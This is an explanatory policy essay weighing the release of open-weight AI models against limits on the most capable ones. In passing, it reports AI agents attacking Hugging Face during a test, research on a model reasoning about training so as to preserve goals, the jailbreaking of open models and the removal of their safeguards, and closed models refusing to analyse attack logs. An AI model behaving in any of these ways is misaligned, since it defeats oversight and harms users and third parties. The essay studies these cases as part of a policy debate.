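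The same reasoning can count against passing a law because, as the OECD points out, the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. Suppose a law costs 30 over its lifetime and prevents the whole harm of 500 if the danger is real, which again has a 10% chance. If nobody can repeal the law, passing it now is worth 50 − 30 = 20. If lawmakers instead wait a year to learn whether the danger is real, they avoid passing an unnecessary law, but a real danger does 50 of its harm before they act. Waiting is therefore worth 10% of (450 − 30), or 42. Passing a law now that lapses after a year unless renewed is worth about 44, if that year costs only 3 when there is no danger.

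| Expected value (invented numbers) | Act now, irreversibly | Wait a year and learn | Act now, reversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | 10 | 45 | 49 |
| Passing a law | 20 | 42 | 44 |

The option value argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. The same argument is a reason to worry about laws that are hard to repeal, as the US restrictions on encryption were.

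These examples assume that knowledge arrives with time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a similar assumption and finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually. It also finds that faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

People may discover the harms of AI only by using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models adoption over two periods on that assumption. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Gans's. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 25%. If people can learn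 from the first period and then stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%, because the first period shows them whether AI is harmful. If they can't stop, full adoption is best only below about 15%.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. They recommend a cap on how fast a company can scale up a technology, which the regulator raises faster or slower as information comes in. They prove that this cap gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how far its interests differ from society's. The cap is also the only policy of this kind that the regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway. They don't say how high it should be.

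In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call was premature, because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm" and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack fits Gans's assumption, though uncomfortably, because people learned what those agents would do by running them.

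### Precaution in international law

Small island states made the case for precaution in the climate negotiations of 1991, when the science was less certain than it is now. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," said Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

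They argue that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of law, citing its spread from environmental treaties to agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and that it creates a duty to act. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take care to prevent damage by the companies they sponsor if there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the science is insufficient.

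The last step in the argument rests on the human right to life, which the UN Human Rights Committee interprets as requiring states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats, including some that are not imminent. In a case against Australia, the committee considered a danger from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. Human rights treaties don't bind AI companies directly, but they require states to control dangerous private activities on their territory, including those that threaten people abroad. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must keep assessing the risks of AI and set up a legal framework for licensing and supervising it.

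Several of these steps are open to dispute, as the sources cited for them show. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and in 2011 the sea tribunal itself saw only a trend in that direction. Some lawyers think the principle still applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues would also shift the burden of proof to developers, who know the most about their products, but the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to read precaution that way. Human rights bodies have yet to consider AI as a threat to human survival. Even if the duty exists, Druzin and colleagues leave open what kind of regulation would fulfil it.

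The weaker claim, that precaution permits a state to act, has stronger legal support. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's appeal body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority view among qualified and respected scientists. The EU's courts have allowed protective measures before the seriousness of a risk is fully apparent. A government that restricted dangerous AI models and then faced a trade complaint could use these rulings in its defence, though the law is currently less useful for compelling a government to act.

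### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that the strong version forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, since each carries some risk. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates this problem. It came out of a test, so a rule against every plausible and serious danger would forbid both releasing untested models and testing them.

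Another objection is that a large enough imagined harm can justify any policy. The break-even probability is the cost of a rule divided by the harm, so it shrinks towards zero as the harm grows. If someone values the harm of human extinction at a trillion, a ban that costs 100 breaks even at a chance of one in ten billion, and nobody can show that the chance is smaller than that. Opponents of the ban can do the same by imagining that the model would have helped to stop a pandemic that kills everyone, so the result depends on what each side imagines.

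One reply, which Sunstein himself accepts, is to reserve precaution for catastrophic or irreversible harm. Where a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he favours what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, with a large margin of safety and the cheapest effective measures. Druzin and colleagues use this well against critics such as the law professor John McGinnis, who cites Sunstein in arguing that regulators should wait until they know more about AI's existential risks. But the reply works only when a single course of action could end in catastrophe, and both releasing a model and withholding it may carry that risk. Reserving precaution for catastrophic harms also doesn't exclude imagined ones, because the harms people imagine are usually catastrophic.

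Proportionality, the solution Steel favours, does better. It can settle the argument about cheap rules, because few people who take a danger seriously would put its probability below 0.4%. But informed people might put the probability at 5% or at 40%, and nobody could prove them wrong, so proportionality can't settle the argument about a ban with a break-even probability of 20%.

The most useful reply to the problem of imagined harms is to disregard dangers that fall below a threshold of plausibility. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which is about whether AI systems might suffer, explains the problem with a numerical threshold: people who are deeply uncertain about a probability can't tell which side of the threshold it falls on. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have the same problem. A threshold could instead require a known mechanism and some partial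 demonstration of it. Attacks on computer networks by AI agents acting without human direction clearly meet this standard, because they have happened. Human extinction is a harder case because, although agents have acted against their developers' wishes, the step from there to extinction still rests on argument and expert opinion.

A threshold like this also excludes dangers nobody has thought of yet, which some supporters of precaution worry about most. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a condition under which such unknowns justify the safer option. The decision-maker multiplies the weight they give to unlisted outcomes by the least advantage the safer option would have in them. If the result is larger than the riskier option's advantage in the listed outcomes, the safer option wins. This only works if most surprises are unpleasant and people can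 tell which option is safer. Both assumptions are reasonable for an untested model that may be able to break into networks. They are much harder to defend for open-weight models as a class, because people also find good uses for them that nobody predicted, and a ban could have unpleasant surprises too.

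## The case for open access to models

The best-known argument for open-weight models is a letter Nvidia published on 24 July 2026. It begins with the 1980s, when many people believed that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Some programmers shared theirs, and open-source software now supports most of the internet. The signatories think the United States faces a similar choice with AI. They claim that open weights widen access, increase competition, give customers more control, let outsiders find flaws and prevent dependence on a few closed models.

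### Who signed and what they gain

None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out. They included hardware companies, investors, small AI developers and non-profits such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and Amazon joined later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's copy of the letter has an undated list of more than 270 names.

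*25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains what several of the first signatories stand to gain. Nvidia announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, which could help make its chips the industry standard. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents computing power to people who run open models, so it is hedging against dependence on one supplier. Meta gives its Llama models away, which makes it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups, most of which can't afford to train a large model of their own.

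The companies that stayed away had interests too. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Signing didn't oblige OpenAI or Google to release anything, so it may have been a small commitment for them. Both sides have money at stake, so the signatories' claims have to be judged on their merits.

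### Access and price

The first claim is that open access lets start-ups, universities and public institutions build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier-model prices for every task. They can use the most expensive models only for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialised ones for everything else.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has published independent price comparisons. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the prices of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of older closed models from Anthropic that had similar hacking skills. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.

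| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated attack on a company network, 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short hacking task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short hacking task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

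The short tasks give the fairer comparison, because the open and closed models in each pair finished the same work. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much as its closed counterpart, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 2.2% as much. The saving on the $1.19 attack is smaller than it looks, because DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network than the closed models that cost $85. AISI tested only hacking and used the developers' advertised prices, so the savings may differ for other work, such as medical note-taking.

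These figures also don't prove that openness made the models cheap. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a policy brief from October 2026, explains how openness could lower prices. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, so hosts compete with one another and push the price towards the cost of computing. But AISI used the Chinese developers' own advertised prices, which may be low because the models are efficient or because the developers want to win customers.

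Comparing the price of one model before and after its weights are released would separate these explanations. GLM-5.3 would be a good candidate. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its developer, Z.ai, began selling hosted access about two weeks before the weights were due, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. If other hosts then undercut those prices, the difference would roughly measure what openness saves customers.

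The evidence on adoption is weaker. The signatories predict benefits for factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms but give no figures. According to the Manhattan Institute brief, developers who want a model they can run themselves increasingly start with the Chinese models Qwen or DeepSeek. The later signatories include companies better known for buying AI than for selling it, such as DoorDash, Spotify and Uber. Their signatures suggest they want the option of using open models but don't show how much they use them or save by doing so. For universities and small firms, the economic argument therefore depends mostly on prices.

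The main reply is that people can also get access through hosted models. A small company can rent a cheap closed model, and many users of open models rent them from a host anyway. Having the weights matters most to users who want to change the model or keep their own copy away from other companies. It matters little to those who only want inexpensive answers, though releasing the weights may have lowered the price they pay.

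### Competition

The signatories expect open weights to create competition among chip makers, cloud companies and application developers as well as model developers. Axios expects AI to become more like a commodity if open models win, which would reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. If governments restrict open models, access could become more expensive.

Open weights let more people use a model, but they don't give those people the means to train the next one, which someone still has to pay for. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, mentions that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors expect less from a company that gives its main product away. The Manhattan Institute brief adds that American companies release open models voluntarily and irregularly, so other businesses can't plan around them. Competition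 from open models therefore depends on companies that have some other reason to publish them, such as selling chips. If those companies lost interest, the old weights would remain available but gradually fall behind newer models.

### Control by the customer

A business that builds on a hosted model depends on the provider, which can raise the price, change the model or retire it. AISI warns about the risks of open weights, but agrees that they offer a dependable base that providers can't alter or withdraw, and that customers can run them without sending data to anyone.

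Some work requires control over where and how a model runs. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a law firm's analysis, describes using closed models for general drafting and analysis, where they are often better, and open ones for classified or legally privileged material that must stay on the premises. Open models are also useful when a regulator or court needs an audit trail. Hugging Face needed this control for a different reason after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Axios reported that commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. This single incident doesn't settle whether openness helps defenders more than attackers.

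A provider could meet part of this need by promising in a contract to keep data private and old versions running. The customer would have to trust that promise, but the provider would run and secure the model. Customers who run their own copy also take on its faults. The Manhattan Institute brief cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier than American ones to "jailbreak", or prompt into bypassing their safeguards. Several also wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. Customers can correct these faults in a model they have downloaded, but they may not have the skill to do so.

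### What researchers can do with weights

The signatories also claim that open weights let a broad community of researchers examine models and find their weaknesses. Researchers can study what a model does through hosted access, by sending it prompts and reading the answers. They need the weights to study how it produces those answers, because that requires reading and altering the numbers inside the network while it runs.

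Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published an example of the first kind in October 2026. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its answers might be used to train future models. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests. In some cases the model reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. They call this update-aware reasoning, and worry that a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training, keep those goals and pursue them afterwards. In their examples, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

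Hosted access would probably have been enough for this discovery, provided the service showed the model's full reasoning. American developers try to hide the reasoning of their frontier models, though Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* mentions a recent paper with simple methods for extracting it. Højmark and Newman also want researchers to study this behaviour throughout training. The finished weights aren't enough for that, so the developer has to give outsiders access while it is still training the model.

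A neuron in a neural network is a simple calculating unit that takes a positive or negative value in response to each piece of text. Researchers long thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, and that nobody could therefore understand a network by looking at its neurons one at a time. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, disagrees in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). After preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

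If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network directly instead of first training a second model to untangle it. He gives the example of a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence. Someone who saw only the final neuron might have thought its functions were unrelated. But the essay is informal, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and on how many of a neuron's weak responses the researcher includes.

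Because the weights of many models are public, other people could check this line of work quickly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, was published on 10 November. Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended one of its measurements from one model to 23. The test switches off all but the most active neurons to find how many a model needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, which left much more to understand. The share of neurons needed was lower in the largest model, at 21.5% compared with 37.9% in the smallest, which seems to favour Cammarata's view.

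Nobody could have done this through an ordinary API, which doesn't let customers switch off neurons. It is a good example of the scrutiny that the signatories describe, though Goodfire is one of them. Researchers at Anthropic, which did not sign, also use open weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied neurons in open-weight models and found that these neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model.

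AISI likewise states that some safety research requires model weights, including some of its Model Transparency team's work, but it doesn't specify which projects. AISI ran the same hacking tests on open and closed models, so it did not need the closed models' weights to measure how well they could hack.

The best reply to the argument from research is that developers can give the weights to a few thousand researchers without releasing them to everyone. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might eventually restrict some weights to verified users. This would suit an institute like AISI much better than a pseudonymous researcher like inneratom-ai, and it might give companies a say in who investigates their products. Much of the neuron research also used models well below the frontier, so it supports keeping moderately capable models open more strongly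 than it supports releasing the most capable ones.

### A few closed points of failure

The signatories also warn against relying on a small number of closed models, which attackers can breach and which can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The July attack on Hugging Face supports part of this warning, because the agents that carried it out belonged to a company that offers mostly closed models. But they attacked during a test, and publishing the weights of finished models would not have stopped them.

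Open weights are much better at reducing one danger of concentration than the other. The danger they reduce more is that a few companies could control the best models and so decide who uses AI and on what terms. An open-weight model limits that power because its developer can't take it back from a customer it no longer wants to serve.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise the other danger, a weakness shared by every product that depends on the same model. Openness doesn't necessarily reduce this danger. If most developers start with Qwen or DeepSeek, a flaw in either could end up in everything they build. Outsiders might find the flaw sooner because they can inspect the weights, but they would then have to persuade each developer to fix it.

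### Why a model is harder to patch than software

This difficulty is the main objection to the signatories' comparison with open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, its maintainers publish a corrected version. Not everyone installs it, but most users have a good reason to, because the flaw exposes their own computers.

A model's flaws may endanger people other than its users. Suppose a model's refusal training is so weak that anyone can get it to help with a cyberattack. The developer can publish a better version, but a criminal will keep the old one because it will still help. AISI emphasises that the developer's loss of control over a released model is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open models as limited.

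The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are difficult to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. That answers people who want a ban, but a developer can't use it to decide when a particular model is too dangerous to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei also opposes a ban and accepts the claims about access, competition and control, but rejects the one about safety.

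Some developers of open models have gone further than the signatories. Thinking Machines is a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched to promote open models three days after the letter. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward". Before releasing a model, the company wants to test which harmful tasks the model can complete and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. Both companies still favour open weights, so supporting openness doesn't require releasing every model immediately.

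### Universities and public provision

Weights are of little use to a university that can't run them. Some open models work on a personal device, but the largest need specialised hardware. In the studies of neurons, the largest model that inneratom-ai tested had 35 billion parameters, while Goodfire, a company, examined models with trillions, including Kimi K3.

The signatories therefore ask the government to expand access to computing power for researchers and start-ups, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. Fei-Fei Li has long asked for such public investment. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, notes that the United States became a centre of AI research through close collaboration between companies and universities. Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in that period. Many leading scientists in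 America have since joined closed research organisations, and the campaign says influence over research is moving to Chinese companies that still publish their work.

Governments could provide models as well as computers. The US Department of Energy has started the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models. But a government could also buy researchers computing time and hosted access without asking any company to release its best model. That would be enough for behavioural studies like Apollo's. Studies of neurons would still need weights, though these could come from older or smaller models.

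### If America withdraws

The signatories did not mention China, although their letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Others make the geopolitical argument openly. Hedlin points out that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. If American companies stopped releasing open models, developers in other countries would still want cheap, easily modified models and would get them from China.

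Hedlin thinks this would also make the world less safe. By one estimate, the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity, and he believes it is better placed than China to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove. The United States could spread these safeguards by releasing models that contain them, or share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also expects negotiations to go better if both countries have frontier open-weight models. Otherwise, China might see an American proposal for safety rules as an attempt to damage its industry.

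Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay for safer open models before anyone has built them. Under this arrangement, called an advance market commitment, the government would set performance and safety criteria and pay any American developer that met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no share in the company. Hedlin thinks the sum has to be in the tens of billions of dollars. He would also have federal agencies prefer secure American open models where they need to customise or host a model themselves, and have closed-model companies sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models.

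Safer American models would not remove the Chinese ones, however, and a criminal could choose whichever model had the weakest safeguards. An American model that only matched Kimi K3 would give criminals little that they didn't already have, but one far ahead of every existing open model could give them something new unless its safeguards held. Hedlin wants models at the frontier, so his plan depends heavily on safeguards that developers have yet to perfect. Paying on delivery at least protects taxpayers if nobody can build them.

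The Manhattan Institute brief proposes requiring the leading AI companies to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule in return for an antitrust exemption. The companies want this exemption from Congress so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Each open-weight model would be released only after an independent evaluation of its risks, and companies would not have to release their newest models. The schedule would help other businesses plan, but a model that failed its evaluation would have to wait, so releases could become unpredictable as models became more dangerous.

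## The case for limits on releasing the most capable models

A developer can publish a private model's weights later, but can't make them private again once they are published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight models. Their view is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

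A hosted model can be withdrawn after release. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after the White House flagged a security vulnerability, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Anthropic disputed how serious the vulnerability was, and Techdirt (2026), a technology policy site, thinks the government panicked over nothing. Even if the shutdown was a mistake, it lasted less than three weeks, whereas nobody could have shut the models down if they had been open-weight and the vulnerability serious.

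The developer of an open-weight model cannot detect and ban a user who repeatedly asks for malware, or correct a fault in every copy. Licences are a poor substitute for these powers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used the model for military purposes anyway.

Most people couldn't retrain a large model to remove its safeguards, but one skilled team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper puts the number of open models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

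### How far the argument goes

Few people who make this argument think open weights are bad in general. In August 2026 the writer Scott Alexander looked for the leaders of the campaign against open weights, and reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that nobody would admit to leading it. Most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral.

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Alexander finds this wording ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. A rule that permitted only harmless open models might then exclude every open model near the frontier. So someone can sincerely oppose a ban on open weights and still support a rule that stops the release of the most capable ones.

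Alexander himself would not fight for such limits yet. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects governments to clamp down after the first deaths. If he is right, the models released before then, which nobody can recall, will be only slightly dangerous. He acknowledges the main weakness of this argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

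### Amodei's statement

In his statement of 27 July 2026, published by Anthropic, Amodei says his main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with this fear, since he thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

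His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the model. But he sees no point in banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

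He proposes three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop the smuggling of chips. China makes too few of its own to overtake American developers without them.
- It should crack down on "industrial-scale distillation", which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

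Only the tests would directly limit open release. Amodei mentions one way open models might become safer, citing research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training a model in separate modules. Tse and colleagues describe such work as an attempt to put selected capabilities into modules that the developer can withhold at release, and say it has succeeded only at small scale.

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. This is the weakest part of his plan, because his objection to a ban also applies to a test that only the United States enforces. If an American law kept an untested Chinese model off the market, businesses would obey it, but criminals would download the model anyway. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest, which is plausible, but he gives no similar reason to expect cooperation on cyberattacks.

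### The dispute over distillation

Distillation narrows the gap between open and closed models because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. The student model learns from the answers of a teacher model that another developer has already paid to train. Techdirt, like Amodei, expects the student to stay behind, since its developer has to wait for the teacher's release and then spend time on training.

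Distillation weakens the case for keeping weights private. Even if a company keeps its model on its own servers, a rival could distil it and publish the resulting model. Within months, something close to the original may be impossible to withdraw.

In July, US officials claimed that Moonshot AI had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, TechRadar reported, and several people told Techdirt that Fable 5 had not been available long enough for that. Anthropic had told a Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, if they covertly distilled American models on an industrial scale.

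The companies that signed Nvidia's letter defend distillation by pointing out that developers routinely use one model's outputs to improve, evaluate or check another, and they place this in a long tradition of building on existing technologies. Willison called this defence the one surprising part of the letter. Amodei replied that he has in mind the same "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction that the companies want. The two sides nearly agree on paper, but neither explains where routine use ends and unlawful extraction begins, and the answer could affect companies that have not used distillation.

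Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said on a podcast that calling Chinese open models tainted by theft would put "a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Thinking Machines and the coding start-up Cursor had both built on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, and trained it further on their own data. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that other advocates of open models fear restrictions would also affect models developed without distillation. Critics also consider Anthropic poorly placed to defend intellectual property because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

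Techdirt objects more persuasively that if tests can detect dangerous capabilities no matter how a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. That is mostly right about misuse, but Amodei wants the crackdown because of his first fear, that China will overtake the United States, which safety tests would not prevent. The dispute over distillation is therefore mainly about national power and trade, and it adds little to the case for limiting open release. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also finds the trade argument against open weights more plausible than the claim that free models will destroy investment in frontier models. Free substitutes are little threat if customers still pay for the best models, and if they don't, it is because they don't think those models are worth the price.

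### Steps between closed and open

A developer can open a model gradually. Thinking Machines describes a path that starts with monitored access through an API for a limited group. Next, vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the company's servers, vetted researchers can study its internals, and the public can use it under monitoring. The developer releases the weights last, if at all. Each step is meant to teach the developer something. For example, monitored public use shows how people try to misuse the model while the developer can still stop them.

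The order also gives defenders a head start. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, whereas open release can at most give them an equal one.

Two more proposals would give the decision to someone other than the developer. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator. He runs Google DeepMind, which would be subject to the tests. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, prefers outside evaluators who answer to a government agency.

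| Proposal | Who decides | Test | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | The developer | Does the model add material risk to what existing open models already pose, even without its safeguards? | The most open step that the evidence supports |
| Özcan and colleagues | The developer, following standards that government safety institutes help to set | Has the developer shown that release is safe enough? | Open weights, downloads for verified researchers, or no release |
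| Tse and colleagues | The developer | Has the model crossed a warning line or a red line, allowing for what others could do with the weights? | Full release, restricted or staged release, or suspension |
| Hassabis | A standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the government | Does a model with frontier-level benchmark scores pass the safety assessment? | Voluntary review at first; later, no US deployment without a pass |
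| Anthropic | A government agency, possibly through the courts | Did the developer's or evaluator's assessment find a significant risk of catastrophe? | Fines or a bar on deploying further models |

Thinking Machines has applied its test to its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran internal evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. It found little that existing open models couldn't already do, so it released the weights. The test is sensible for a model behind the frontier, but if every developer compares its model with the previous release, small steps can add up to a large increase in risk. Tse and colleagues warn about this and want developers to review the cumulative trend. Thinking Machines also admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one step to the next.

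*Beyond the Binary* explains how its middle tiers could work. Verified researchers could download the weights under conditions like those of UK Biobank, which vets people before giving them medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without getting its weights. The paper doesn't number its tiers or set thresholds for them.

Özcan and colleagues want common standards because each developer now uses its own to decide which models to release. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potential risk for weapons of mass destruction. That July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Still, when developers decide separately, the most permissive one in effect determines which capabilities become openly available.

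Tse and colleagues define red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. A developer judges where a model falls by considering what it can do, who might exploit it, where people will run it, and how well society can withstand the harm. An open-weight model reaches a line at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because the developer has to assume that a well-resourced group will fine-tune it for the worst use. Better defences can move a model back below the line. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before it opened hosted access to others.

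Under the framework, developers combine these considerations through a "holistic judgment" rather than with numbers, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they found no substantial evidence for it. Amodei, by contrast, includes alignment problems among his reasons for concern about open models.

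### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and the rules end up protecting them instead. Sacks and other critics accuse Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Capture could happen without any conspiracy, through the unequal burden that Narayanan and Kapoor see in licensing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the staff to get through a complex certification process, while most start-ups and open-source developers don't.

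Amodei replies that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal", and that the tests would apply to closed models such as Anthropic's own. He also welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Hassabis would exempt any model that scores below a set of regularly updated benchmarks.

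Each exemption has a drawback. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a small company could publish the weights of a very dangerous model without any of these duties, and a company that gives its models away may well earn less than $500 million. Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capability later. Hassabis's version would already cover such companies, but it would also place the full burden on any start-up that builds a frontier model, the kind of competitor that critics want to protect.

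Companies with an interest in open release also accept the argument from irreversibility, so the charge of regulatory capture doesn't refute it. Thinking Machines and Z.ai both compete by giving models away, and both favour staged release.

Part of the charge still holds, however. Under Hassabis's plan, the leading companies would pay most of the standards body's costs and help design its first tests, although independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board. According to Fortune (2026), a voluntary, industry-funded body is the kind most likely to win Trump's approval. But those same features would give the companies influence over it.

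Holding all models to the same standards can also put open-weight models at a disadvantage. Anthropic's framework would apply the same standards to models of equivalent capability, but would assess each model's danger as deployed, including its active safeguards. A hosted model would get credit for its filters and monitoring, while an open-weight model presumably wouldn't, since anyone can run it without them. This difference exists because a release can't be undone, and it needn't reflect bias. But closed companies could still sell capabilities that their open rivals aren't allowed to publish, and supporters of limits should count that as a drawback.

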